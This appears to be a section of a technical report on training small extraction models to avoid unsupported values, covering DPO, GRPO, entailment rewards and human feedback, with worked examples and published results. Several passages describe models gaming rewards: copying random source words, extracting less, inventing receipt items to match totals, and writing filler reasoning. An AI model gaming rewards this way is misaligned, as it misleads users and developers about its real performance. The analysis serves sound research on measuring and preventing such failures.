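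## Training against automatic measures of faithfulness

A restricted decoder can stop an extractor from writing "1978" as Dr Okoye's birth year, but the model still determines whether the field is filled. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only correct records, so it never shows the model a wrong record marked as wrong. Preference optimisation does this with pairs of outputs, one marked as better than the other. Reinforcement learning scores records that the model writes itself. If a program does the marking or scoring, the model learns whatever the program measures, including the program's mistakes.

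### Learning from pairs of records

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on such pairs. For Dr Okoye, the better record y⁺ could leave the birth year empty, and the worse record y⁻ could be identical except for "1978". Let p be the probability that the model in training gives a record, and p₀ the probability that the starting model gave it. The loss is

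L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺) ÷ p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) ÷ p₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this loss from the reinforcement-learning problem of finding the model that maximizes average reward r minus β times its drift from the starting model. The solution gives each record a probability proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y) ÷ β). Solving for r gives β log(p ÷ p₀) plus a constant that is the same for every record of a given source text. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so DPO can compare two records without a separate reward model.

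At the start of training, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.5, doubling the probability of the correct record and halving that of the wrong one reduces the loss to 0.41. The tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both records and cancel out, so training on this pair mainly affects the choice between null and an opening quotation mark. But the loss depends only on how much the probability of the correct record changes relative to that of the wrong one, so it would also be 0.41 if training halved the first and cut the second to an eighth.

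Training moves the model much further from its starting point when β is small. To reduce the loss on one pair to 0.11, training must change the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of about 80 when β is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1.

### What small models have learned from pairs

*MeXtract* (Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem, 2025) applied DPO to small extractors that fill in fields such as licence and year from scientific papers. A large model, Kimi K2, wrote the preferred records. A program made the rejected ones from these by removing commas, turning JSON into Markdown, moving a year out of the permitted range or adding too many entries to a list.

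Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised overall F1 from 63.69 to 64.40 at 0.5 billion parameters, from 68.63 to 69.66 at 1.5 billion, and from 73.06 to 73.23 at 3 billion. F1 is not a measure of faithfulness, and some of the improvement may come from fewer unreadable records, which the evaluation replaced with empty ones after three failed attempts. Some of the damaged records contained invented entries, but the program added them to break a length limit, and the model never saw a plausible but false licence of an allowed length marked as worse. Alyafeai and colleagues suggest that their models may hallucinate attributes, but they don't report precision with and without DPO.

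Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, trained models directly for faithfulness, though in summarisation. To create the unfaithful examples for DPO, they had a language model replace names and other details in good summaries with false ones, then rewrite some sentences to include unsupported information. GPT-4o judged what share of the statements in the trained models' summaries the source supported. For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, that share was 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.77 with DPO. At 1.5 billion it rose from 0.84 to 0.86, and at 3 and 7 billion it stayed at 0.93 and 0.96. GPT-4o's completeness rating for the smallest model also rose slightly, so it did not become more faithful by saying less.

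The kind of injected error mattered. With false details alone, the smallest model scored 0.71, no better than without DPO. Adding a light rewrite raised the score to 0.77, but adding a heavy one left it at 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suspect that heavily altered summaries teach the model to recognise a style instead of an unsupported claim. The result for false details alone is discouraging for extraction, where the most obvious way to make a wrong record is to swap one name for another.

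Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* that synthetic errors often don't resemble the errors models make. They had four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters write summaries, and used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful words. Their most effective method, unlikelihood training, adds a loss of −log(1 − p) for each marked token, where p is the token's probability. This loss falls from 2.3 when p is 0.9 to 0.11 when p is 0.1, and approaches zero as the token becomes unlikely. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would instead keep pushing the probability down without limit.

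The developer of an extractor could use the same approach by collecting false values the model has filled in and pairing each faulty record with a corrected one. Some pairs would also need to correct omissions, because if the better record always has more empty fields, the model can learn to leave fields empty even when the text contains the values. In the closest result from extraction, Šakota and West used preference training to reduce unrelated facts.

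### Scoring the model's own records

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) needs no prepared pairs. For each source text, the model writes a group of records, and a program gives each record i a reward rᵢ. Training then compares the record with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes records with a positive Aᵢ, called the advantage, more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the version given by the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model maximises the group average of

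min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ.

Here ρᵢ is the record's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip limits how much the model can gain from one batch. If ε is 0.2, raising a good record's probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further benefit.

The last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

Dᵢ = p₀ ÷ p − log(p₀ ÷ p) − 1.

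D is zero if the record is as probable as it was under the starting model, 0.19 if its probability has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved. Averaged over many records, D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour, which protects what it already does well but also preserves some of its faults.

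If every record in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the method depends on group size and on variety among the rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers often use far more samples per prompt than with other methods. In Usman's tests, most small models invented answers in every trial, even when the form accepted an empty answer. A reward for blanks can't help such a model, because it never writes a blank to reward. Supervised fine-tuning on records with empty fields should therefore come first.

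### Rewarding correct blanks on receipts

*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a reward that penalises false fills. Its benchmark, ReceiptBench, has 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills with 19 fields each, many of them legitimately empty. The sources are images, so a wrong value may be a misread digit or an invention. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, then trained them with GRPO, using 16 samples per image and a β of 0.01. The reward for each record was the average of the rewards for its fields.

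| | Model gives a value | Model leaves the field blank |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt contains the information | Similarity to the correct value, 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Receipt lacks the information | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose the information is present with probability q, and the model will get the value exactly right if it is. Filling the field earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and leaving it blank earns 0.3(1 − q). Filling pays only if

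q > 0.8(1 − q), or q > 0.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.44.

If the expected similarity is only 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.62. If only similarity were rewarded, and blanks and false fills scored zero, filling would have a higher expected reward than leaving a blank whenever there was any chance that the information was there.

The reward does less to prevent substitutions. If a receipt clearly has an invoice number but the model can't read it, a guess earns at least zero and a blank earns exactly zero, so guessing never lowers the score. On the Okoye form, the same reward would penalise "1978", but it would score the wrong hospital no lower than a blank employer field.

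GRPO can even reinforce a record that contains a false fill. The table shows how Wang and colleagues' reward scores a group of four records for Dr Okoye, assuming that the wrong hospital has a similarity of zero.

| Record | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct values, birth year blank | 0.825 | 1.09 |
| Three correct values, birth year "1978" | 0.625 | 0.36 |
| Wrong hospital as employer, birth year blank | 0.575 | 0.18 |
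| Every field blank | 0.075 | −1.63 |

The record with "1978" has a positive advantage because the empty record lowers the average. Training on this group would make the whole record more likely, including the false birth year. The signal changes as the model improves. If half the records in a group are fully correct and the other half differ only by including "1978", the correct records have an advantage of 1 and the others have −1.

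In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GRPO improved the two larger models and made the smallest much worse. The coverage figures in the table below are this report's approximations, calculated from the paper's F1 and precision figures.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 2B | 0.650 → 0.447 | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 0.772 → 0.779 | 0.813 → 0.869 | 0.74 → 0.71 |
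| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 0.774 → 0.795 | 0.832 → 0.879 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

The paper reports that false positives fell by up to 68.9 per cent in complex fields. The largest drop in its detailed results is for the standardised invoice date, where the 8-billion-parameter model's false positives fell from 410 to 128. For invoice numbers, they fell from 398 to 142. The model made these improvements without losing overall coverage.

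False positives for line items fell less, from 2,079 to 1,664, partly because the model listed fewer items. By the same calculation, coverage of line items fell from about 58 to 55 per cent at 8 billion parameters and from 62 to 53 per cent at 4 billion. The figure of 2,079 exceeds the 2,000 test images, so it must include individual items. Some of these may be real items with a misread price, so not every false positive is necessarily an invention. The paper also doesn't give the number of empty fields, which is needed to calculate a false-fill rate.

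The smallest model's reward rose at first, then dropped sharply around steps 220 to 230 as its drift from the starting model spiked. Wang and colleagues suggest that a 2-billion-parameter model may lack the capacity for this training. However, this model was also the only one from the InternVL family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of family. The model was not exploiting the reward, since the reward fell. Stopping before the collapse, or using a larger β, might have prevented the damage.

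### Rewards that accept near misses

Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a 7-billion-parameter extractor on text with GRPO. The reward is the average similarity between each field and the correct answer. It drops to zero if the output is not valid JSON or lacks a required field. It has no separate penalty for an item absent from the source, but an extra list entry does lower the score, because the similarity of two lists is

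2 × total similarity of the matched entries ÷ (entries predicted + correct entries).

Suppose a text supports three entries. A model that lists all three scores 1. Adding an invented fourth lowers the score to 0.86, and leaving out one of the three lowers it to 0.8. If the other entries are right, adding a doubtful one raises the expected score when it is more likely to be right than wrong. This discourages long lists of guesses, although an invented entry can earn partial credit if it resembles a correct entry that the model missed.

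The reward penalises errors in single values less heavily. It halves the score for a date only when the error reaches a year, so an invented day within the right month lowers the field's score by at most about 6 per cent. Numbers lose credit in proportion to their relative error. If a birth year is treated as a number and the correct value is 1985, "1978" scores more than 0.99. Alyafeai and colleagues avoid much of this problem in their evaluation by subtracting 2010 from publication years before comparing them. Godoy acknowledges a similar weakness with names, where "John Smith" scores highly when the correct name is "John P. Smith".

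GRPO raised Extract-0's average reward from 0.507 to 0.573 on 1,000 test tasks, while the share of valid JSON rose from 79.9 to 89.0 per cent. Dividing the average reward by the share of valid JSON gives about 0.63 per valid output before GRPO and 0.64 after it. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from producing valid JSON more often, and better content can account for only a little of it.

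The paper's rule for the drift penalty also seems backwards. The stated aim is to keep drift within a range, but the rule halves the penalty weight β when the model has drifted too far and increases it when the model has drifted too little. If the training code followed this rule, the penalty would have weakened when the model had already drifted too far.

*Beyond path selection* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter scientific extractor with a reward that includes a check against the source. The model must cite the part of the sentence that supports a relation, and one term in the reward checks whether the citation appears in the original text. Copying a whole sentence would always pass this check, so the reward also penalizes long citations. Another term rewards reasoning that follows certain patterns, with phrases such as "leads to", but a model could add these phrases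 without reasoning any better.

The table gives F1 scores on SciER, a set of annotated scientific papers.

| Training | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.8 | 42.2 |
| GRPO with F1 as the reward | 76.2 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with the combined reward | 77.6 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuning on templated reasoning, then the combined reward | 84.4 | 66.8 |

The combined reward helped, especially with relations, but Li and colleagues added several terms at once, so the citation check may have contributed little to the gain. They also did not count unsupported items.

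### When only the final answer earns a reward

Many small models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, found that the answer is often better supported than the reasoning. They tested small models on answering questions from a supporting passage, not on extraction. On news questions, 67.4 per cent of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were faithful to the passage, but only 6 per cent of its responses had reasoning free of unfaithful sentences. Some of those sentences did not affect the answer. When Nie and colleagues looked only at the steps that mattered most to the answer, 39.1 per cent of the responses had no unfaithful steps.

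When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a successful response shares the credit, including any false statement in the reasoning. During this training, the DeepSeek model's answers became more faithful while its reasoning became less so. To show that false steps can cause harm on other questions, Nie and colleagues took responses with right answers and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false steps. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5 per cent of these. This rate is probably higher than it would be for typical questions, because the researchers kept the most damaging of five candidates each time.

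The method, FaithRL, uses an automatic detector to check each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer is right, each faithful sentence gets a reward of 1 and each unfaithful one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, the whole response gets −1. When the detector finds an unfaithful sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from the text before that sentence. The table gives the percentage of final answers that the passage supported, averaged over five datasets.

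| Model | Original | Reward for the answer only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |

The answer-only reward helped one model, made little difference to another and made the third clearly less faithful. FaithRL did better on all three. On news questions that the DeepSeek model answered correctly, it cut the share of unfaithful reasoning sentences from 21.0 to 7.5 per cent. The model that judged these sentences was not the detector used in training, so the improvement is not just the result of training to score well on that detector.

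When trained with the sentence scores alone, without the new continuations, the DeepSeek model gave answers that were only 67.2 per cent faithful, barely better than before training. The model could also score well with sentences that were correct but added nothing, so Nie and colleagues had to add a penalty for sentences that repeated earlier ones.

An extractor that quotes evidence before each value could develop the same fault. If the reward depends only on the value, a correct start date also reinforces the quotation before it, even if the model invented that quotation. Checking the quotation separately would remove the incentive to invent one.

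### Copying at random and saying little

The simplest automatic reward for faithfulness is the share of output values that a program can find in the source text. It needs no labelled records, but a model can get the full reward without extracting anything useful. Any word or phrase from the sentence about Dr Okoye would count as correct in any field, so the model could enter "2019" as her birth year or "joined" as her employer. Only the drift penalty would then keep the model close to what it learned in fine-tuning.

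A model can also increase its reward by extracting less. A record with three correct values and the false year "1978" scores 0.75, while one that contains only Dr Okoye's name scores 1. Removing just the false year would also give a score of 1, so the reward doesn't favor the fuller record over the nearly empty one.

An entailment model makes it harder to pass by copying random words from the source, because a sentence such as "Dr Okoye's employer is joined" should fail. But it can still favour short outputs. If each item independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a record with one item passes 95 per cent of the time, while a record with four items, all of which must pass, does so about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

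Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, saw this happen in summarisation. They trained versions of T5 to write one-sentence summaries of news articles. The reward combined the log-probability that the article entails the summary with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. With the same settings, the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at roughly the original length, but the 220-million-parameter model began writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones. Its entailment score kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem.

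For the 11-billion-parameter model, Roit and colleagues also asked people whether the article supported each summary. The filtered version in the table was trained only on summaries that the entailment model had accepted, without reward training. The two reward-trained versions also differed in how randomly they sampled their output.

| Training | Supported, entailment model | Supported, human raters | Average length in tokens |
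|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, stronger drift penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reward, weaker drift penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

Most of the improvement was real, although the entailment model was far too lenient. With the weaker penalty, the entailment model's score rose by 31 points and the human score by 29. Training with the reward also worked much better than filtering the training data with the same model. Human raters found that the shorter summaries covered the important points better. Omissions matter more in extraction, because an extractor that leaves out a requested field has failed, even though a good one-sentence summary can leave out details.

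The errors that remained would be serious in an extractor. In 28 of 39 unsupported summaries, the model had added a detail, usually a name, number, place or role, that the article did not mention. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which he had been, but the article didn't give his job. The entailment model passed most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on its own knowledge, so the reward didn't penalize them and training couldn't remove them.

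Rewarding a model for internal consistency, such as items that add up to the total, can encourage it to invent data. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes changed a price or added a tax item that was not on the receipt to make the items match the total.

Comparing each field with a complete labelled record, including its blanks, closes most of these loopholes, because random copying and unnecessary blanks both lose reward. This requires labels for every training text. Without them, a developer could reward source support, track coverage on a smaller labelled set, and stop training when coverage starts to fall. A reward model trained on human labels could replace the string or entailment check, but the extractor could learn to exploit that model's mistakes too.

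## Reinforcement learning from human judgements of faithfulness

Automatic checks can miss a plausible guess or a phrase copied from the source into the wrong field, but a person reading the source can often catch both. Developers can ask people to judge a model's output, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a small extractor. The evidence is indirect because it comes from question-answering models, summarisers and general-purpose assistants, some of them far larger.

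### From human marks to a reward

For an extractor, the procedure would have four steps.

1. A fine-tuned extractor fills in records for a set of texts.
2. People compare each item with its text and mark it as supported or unsupported, following the task's list of permitted steps. They also mark each empty field as rightly or wrongly empty.
3. A reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, learns to predict these marks.
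4. The extractor writes records for new texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring records more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

Let m be 1 if the rater marked item i as supported and 0 if not, and let r(x, i) be the reward model's score for that item given the source text x. The loss is

L = −m log σ(r(x, i)) − (1 − m) log(1 − σ(r(x, i))),

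where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If a rater marked "1978" as unsupported and the reward model gives it a score of 2, the loss is 2.13. With a score of −2, it is 0.13.

Most published work uses preferences between whole outputs instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rank four to nine outputs for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

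L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The difference between the two scores is the predicted log odds that a person prefers the first output, so a difference of 2 means a predicted probability of 88 per cent.

Two records for Dr Okoye show how much a preference leaves out.

| Field | Record A | Mark | Record B | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Dr Amara Okoye | Supported | Dr Amara Okoye | Supported |
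| Employer | Lagos clinic | Supported | Empty | Wrongly empty |
| Start date | 2019-03 | Supported | 2019-03 | Supported |
| Birth year | 1978 | Unsupported | Empty | Rightly empty |

If the rater prefers A because it is more complete, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring fuller records higher, which would reward the false birth year. If the rater prefers B, the reward model may learn to score emptier records higher. The item marks identify both errors.

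Scores learned from preferences also have no fixed zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. They show which record is better, but not whether the better one is good enough. When scores are learned from marks on individual items, a score of zero means a 50 per cent chance that the item is supported, so a developer can choose a cut-off.

### InstructGPT: less invention than GPT-3, more than fine-tuning alone

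Ouyang and colleagues used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors. The models first learned from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters then learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts.

Some of the test prompts supplied a text and called for an answer based only on that text, as in summarisation. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time on these prompts, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. That comparison leaves out the intermediate stage, but OpenAI's January 2022 blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives a figure for each of the three models, combined across model sizes.

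| Model | Rate of invented content |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled the rate. The paper and the blog post give different final figures, but both are well above 7.8 per cent.

The likely reason is that the raters were not judging faithfulness alone. Ouyang and colleagues told them to prioritise helpfulness when comparing outputs for training, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Extraction made up just 1.9 per cent of the prompts used for the reward model, or 8.7 per cent together with summarisation and questions about a supplied text. The fine-tuned model may also have invented less because it wrote less. The result is a reason for caution about rewarding general preference,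 but it doesn't show that rewarding faithfulness would fail. Lin, Gao and colleagues likewise observed that conventional training often leads assistants to make more false claims, although they measured whether claims were true, not whether a source supported them.

The paper reports some results for the smaller models on SQuADv2, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. The prompt told the models to write "Not in background" for those. The table gives the models' F1 scores when the prompt included worked examples.

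| Training | 1.3B | 6B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58.9 | 62.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46.6 | 53.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.1 | 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in | 58.3 | 63.8 |

Both kinds of training on assistant tasks made the small models worse at reading, and mixing in ordinary pretraining text restored their scores. Raising the drift penalty to 100 times its default did not restore the scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. For an extractor, mixing some correct records into reinforcement learning might be a better safeguard than a stronger penalty, though nobody appears to have tested this. The F1 scores don't show how often the models answered unanswerable questions.

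### GopherCite: a program checks the quotation and people check the support

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) uses human judgements that are much closer to faithfulness. Its system, GopherCite, answers a question and quotes a passage from a web page as evidence. A restricted decoder ensures that the quotation is verbatim. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and chose the better of two answers.

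Raters caught errors that a search for the quotation would miss. When the model was asked for the date when the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted real lines that contain no date. Raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the model replied that they are the only fruit that does, and gave a quotation that supported this. Raters marked that answer as supported but not plausible, because it doesn't answer the question. An extractor makes a similar mistake when it puts the clinic in the name field.

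The answering model had 280 billion parameters. The reward model had 7 billion and learned from 33,242 rated pairs, using both the preferences and the marks. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible, on 115 short factual questions and 121 questions that needed an explanation.

| Method | Short answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
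| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short answers) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single answer by about 10 points, although each figure had a margin of error of 7 to 8 points. Using the reward model to select the best of 64 answers from the supervised model added 30 points on short questions, without any reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of answers, so there is less to choose from. Generating 64 answers takes a lot of compute for a model of that size, but may be practical for a small extractor that writes short records.

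The reward model also helped GopherCite decline questions. A program replaced low-scoring answers with "I don't know" and kept about 70 per cent of all answers. Of those it kept, more than 90 per cent of the short answers and 80 per cent of the explanations were supported and plausible. The reward model's scores were better for choosing which answers to replace than the answering model's own probabilities. A developer could use the same method on an extractor, emptying every field whose score falls below a cut-off. This would target false fills directly but reduce coverage somewhat.

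Menick and colleagues also tried supervised models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using the reward model to choose among their answers. The largest model did best, but this comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it gives little evidence of how well that training would work on small models.

### Feedback from users of extractive question answering

Hired raters are expensive, but a system's users already look at its answers. *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) studies whether a system that answers questions with text copied from a supplied passage can learn from users who mark its answers as right or wrong. In this setting, known as bandit learning, the system gets feedback only on the answer it gave and is never shown the correct one. An extractor would get the same kind of signal from an office worker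 who rejects "2019" as a birth year without correcting it.

Gao and colleagues simulated user feedback with six labelled datasets. They first trained models on 64 or 1,024 examples, then updated them with the simulated feedback. The models improved consistently on the datasets based on Wikipedia, and models that started weaker gained more.

Feedback from real users may be less reliable than feedback based on a dataset with correct answers. In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore deployed a question-answering system to people seeking information. Over thousands of interactions, the users' feedback improved the models and showed potential for adapting them to new subjects.

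*Dueling bandits* take the idea further by using feedback to choose between models. *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) compares several approaches, one of which picks the model with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N ÷ n),

where N is the number of questions so far and n is the number of times that model has been tried. Suppose users have approved 90 per cent of 80 records from one extractor and 80 per cent of 20 from another. The values are 1.24 and 1.48, so the next text goes to the second extractor, because its quality is less certain. The feedback in this study was again simulated.

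These studies resemble extraction in that the system has to choose the right words from a text. But every answer comes from the passage, so the studies show that feedback can reduce wrong choices, not whether it can reduce invented answers.

### HARPO: human span labels and small models

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the proposed procedure with models of the right size. It trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write faithful summaries and answers without becoming worse at creative writing. The human judgements come from RAGTruth, a public dataset in which annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support.

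The reward model was Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO to decide whether a response contained unsupported content and to mark the unsupported words. The training reward was 1 point for valid output, and up to 2 if the verdict was right and the marked words matched the annotators'. The table compares the model with other judges on the RAGTruth test set. Precision and recall are for flagging responses as unfaithful.

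| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 93.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.5 | 93.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training on the labels | 81.0 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO on the labels | 85.9 | 71.6 | 78.1 |

GPT-4o found nearly all the bad responses, but the annotators had accepted over two-fifths of the responses it flagged. Training on the human labels taught a much smaller model which responses the annotators would accept, but also made it lenient. It missed more than a quarter of the bad responses overall and 39 per cent of the bad summaries. It was even worse at finding the exact words the annotators had marked, with an F1 of 50.4 for overlap. This would matter for an extractor that needs a separate score for each field.

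In the second stage, a response scored 1 if the reward model flagged nothing, and otherwise minus the share of the text it flagged. Responses with no flags could also earn a reward for good writing. An extractor would need a reward for coverage instead, because an empty record would otherwise score 1.

The table gives the percentage of responses that the reward model judged unfaithful, before and after training.

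| Model | Summaries | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11.07 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.07 → 2.41 | 4.69 → 2.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.34 → 1.08 | 3.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.05 → 1.56 | 1.88 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.93 → 1.56 | 2.90 → 1.17 |

For Qwen3 4B, the number of flagged summaries fell from 61 to 9 out of 831. However, the same reward model provided the training signal and judged the results, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. If training replaced errors that the reward model detects with errors that it misses, the measured rate would fall even if the true rate did not. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also didn't compare the result with supervised fine-tuning on faithful summaries, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

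Their other experiments help to explain the InstructGPT result. When they rewarded Qwen3 4B only for good writing, the share of unfaithful summaries rose from 7.3 to 24.3 per cent. When they rewarded it only for faithfulness, the share fell to 0.7 per cent, but the responses became shorter and the model's score on difficult general prompts fell from 11.2 to 5.3. An extractor rewarded only for faithfulness would probably leave fields out.

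### What raters notice and what they miss

Human raters can apply a task's rules on reformatting and inference, which are hard to program. The RAGTruth comparison suggests that a reward model can learn some of these rules from labels, since it accepted many responses that GPT-4o wrongly flagged.

Human labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training raters agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one rater. If each comparison had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently, each rater would be right about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The majority of three raters would be right about 93 per cent of the time, at three times the cost.

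More specific questions can help annotators agree. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) collected separate judgements on different aspects of answers averaging roughly 65 words, as well as preferences between whole answers. On 300 examples with two annotators each, annotators agreed more on every aspect than on the preferences, because the aspects were defined more concretely. A question such as "Does the text give this birth year?" is even more concrete. But even specific questions don't guarantee agreement on rare errors, as Acharya and colleagues' test showed.

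Long documents make errors easier to miss. A rater can accept "2019-03" after finding one sentence that supports it, but can reject "1978" only after establishing that no sentence in the document gives a birth year. Menick and colleagues made this easier by showing raters only the quotation, and they gave their reward model no more than that. This saves time, but neither the raters nor the reward model can detect a quotation that means something different in context. Menick and colleagues list cherry-picked quotations among the system's limitations.

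Even a short quotation can mislead raters. GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted a page that describes this as the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported. On a set of questions designed to attract false answers, they found 59.3 per cent of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. An extractor has to distinguish a slogan from a statement of fact, even though it doesn't have to establish what is true.

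Mistakes like these become training data. If raters let unsupported birth years pass more often when they are believable, the reward model will learn to score plausibility, and the extractor will get higher rewards for inventing believable years. Ouyang and colleagues describe a related problem in which InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. They suspect this happened partly because they told raters to reward humility.

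Longer training can make the problem worse. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training against a learned reward typically improves real quality at first and then reduces it. Developers therefore need new human ratings of the trained model's output as well as the reward model's scores. Menick and colleagues repeated their cycle of rating and training four times for short answers and twice more for longer ones.

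### Reward or corrected records

Collecting these judgements takes a lot of human work. GopherCite used 33,242 rated pairs, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used more than 64,000 comparisons of summaries. For an extractor, most of the effort would go into confirming correct items. If 2 per cent of an extractor's items are unsupported, marking 20,000 items at 30 seconds each takes about 167 hours and produces only 400 examples of unsupported items. Raters would probably find errors faster by starting with items on which two models disagree.

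Another model can supply some of the labels. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether a system's reasoning was faithful to the documents it had retrieved, and a smaller reward model learned from those judgements. The reward model agreed with human judgements 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for Claude. But the reported kappa values imply chance agreement of only about 50 per cent, so the test must have contained many more unfaithful cases than a good extractor produces. On a good extractor's output, most of the reward model's flags could therefore be false alarms.

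Human judgements may be more useful as corrections than as rewards. "Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" cites an earlier estimate that writing one long answer takes about 15 minutes, much longer than judging one. In extraction, correcting an answer takes little longer than judging it. A rater who rejects "1978" because the text gives no birth year already knows that the field should be empty. The corrected record can go straight into supervised fine-tuning, as the expert's corrections did in Kastor. A reward model can score unlimited new texts without further labels, but it has to be accurate enough to justify the extra stage.

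A program can check whether a value that must be copied verbatim is in the text more easily and reliably than a person can. Human judgements are useful for values copied into the wrong field, and for fields where the task permits inference. A developer could divide the work as GopherCite does, by giving no reward to values that fail a required string check and using the reward model only for those that pass. Raters could then skip the values the program rejected.
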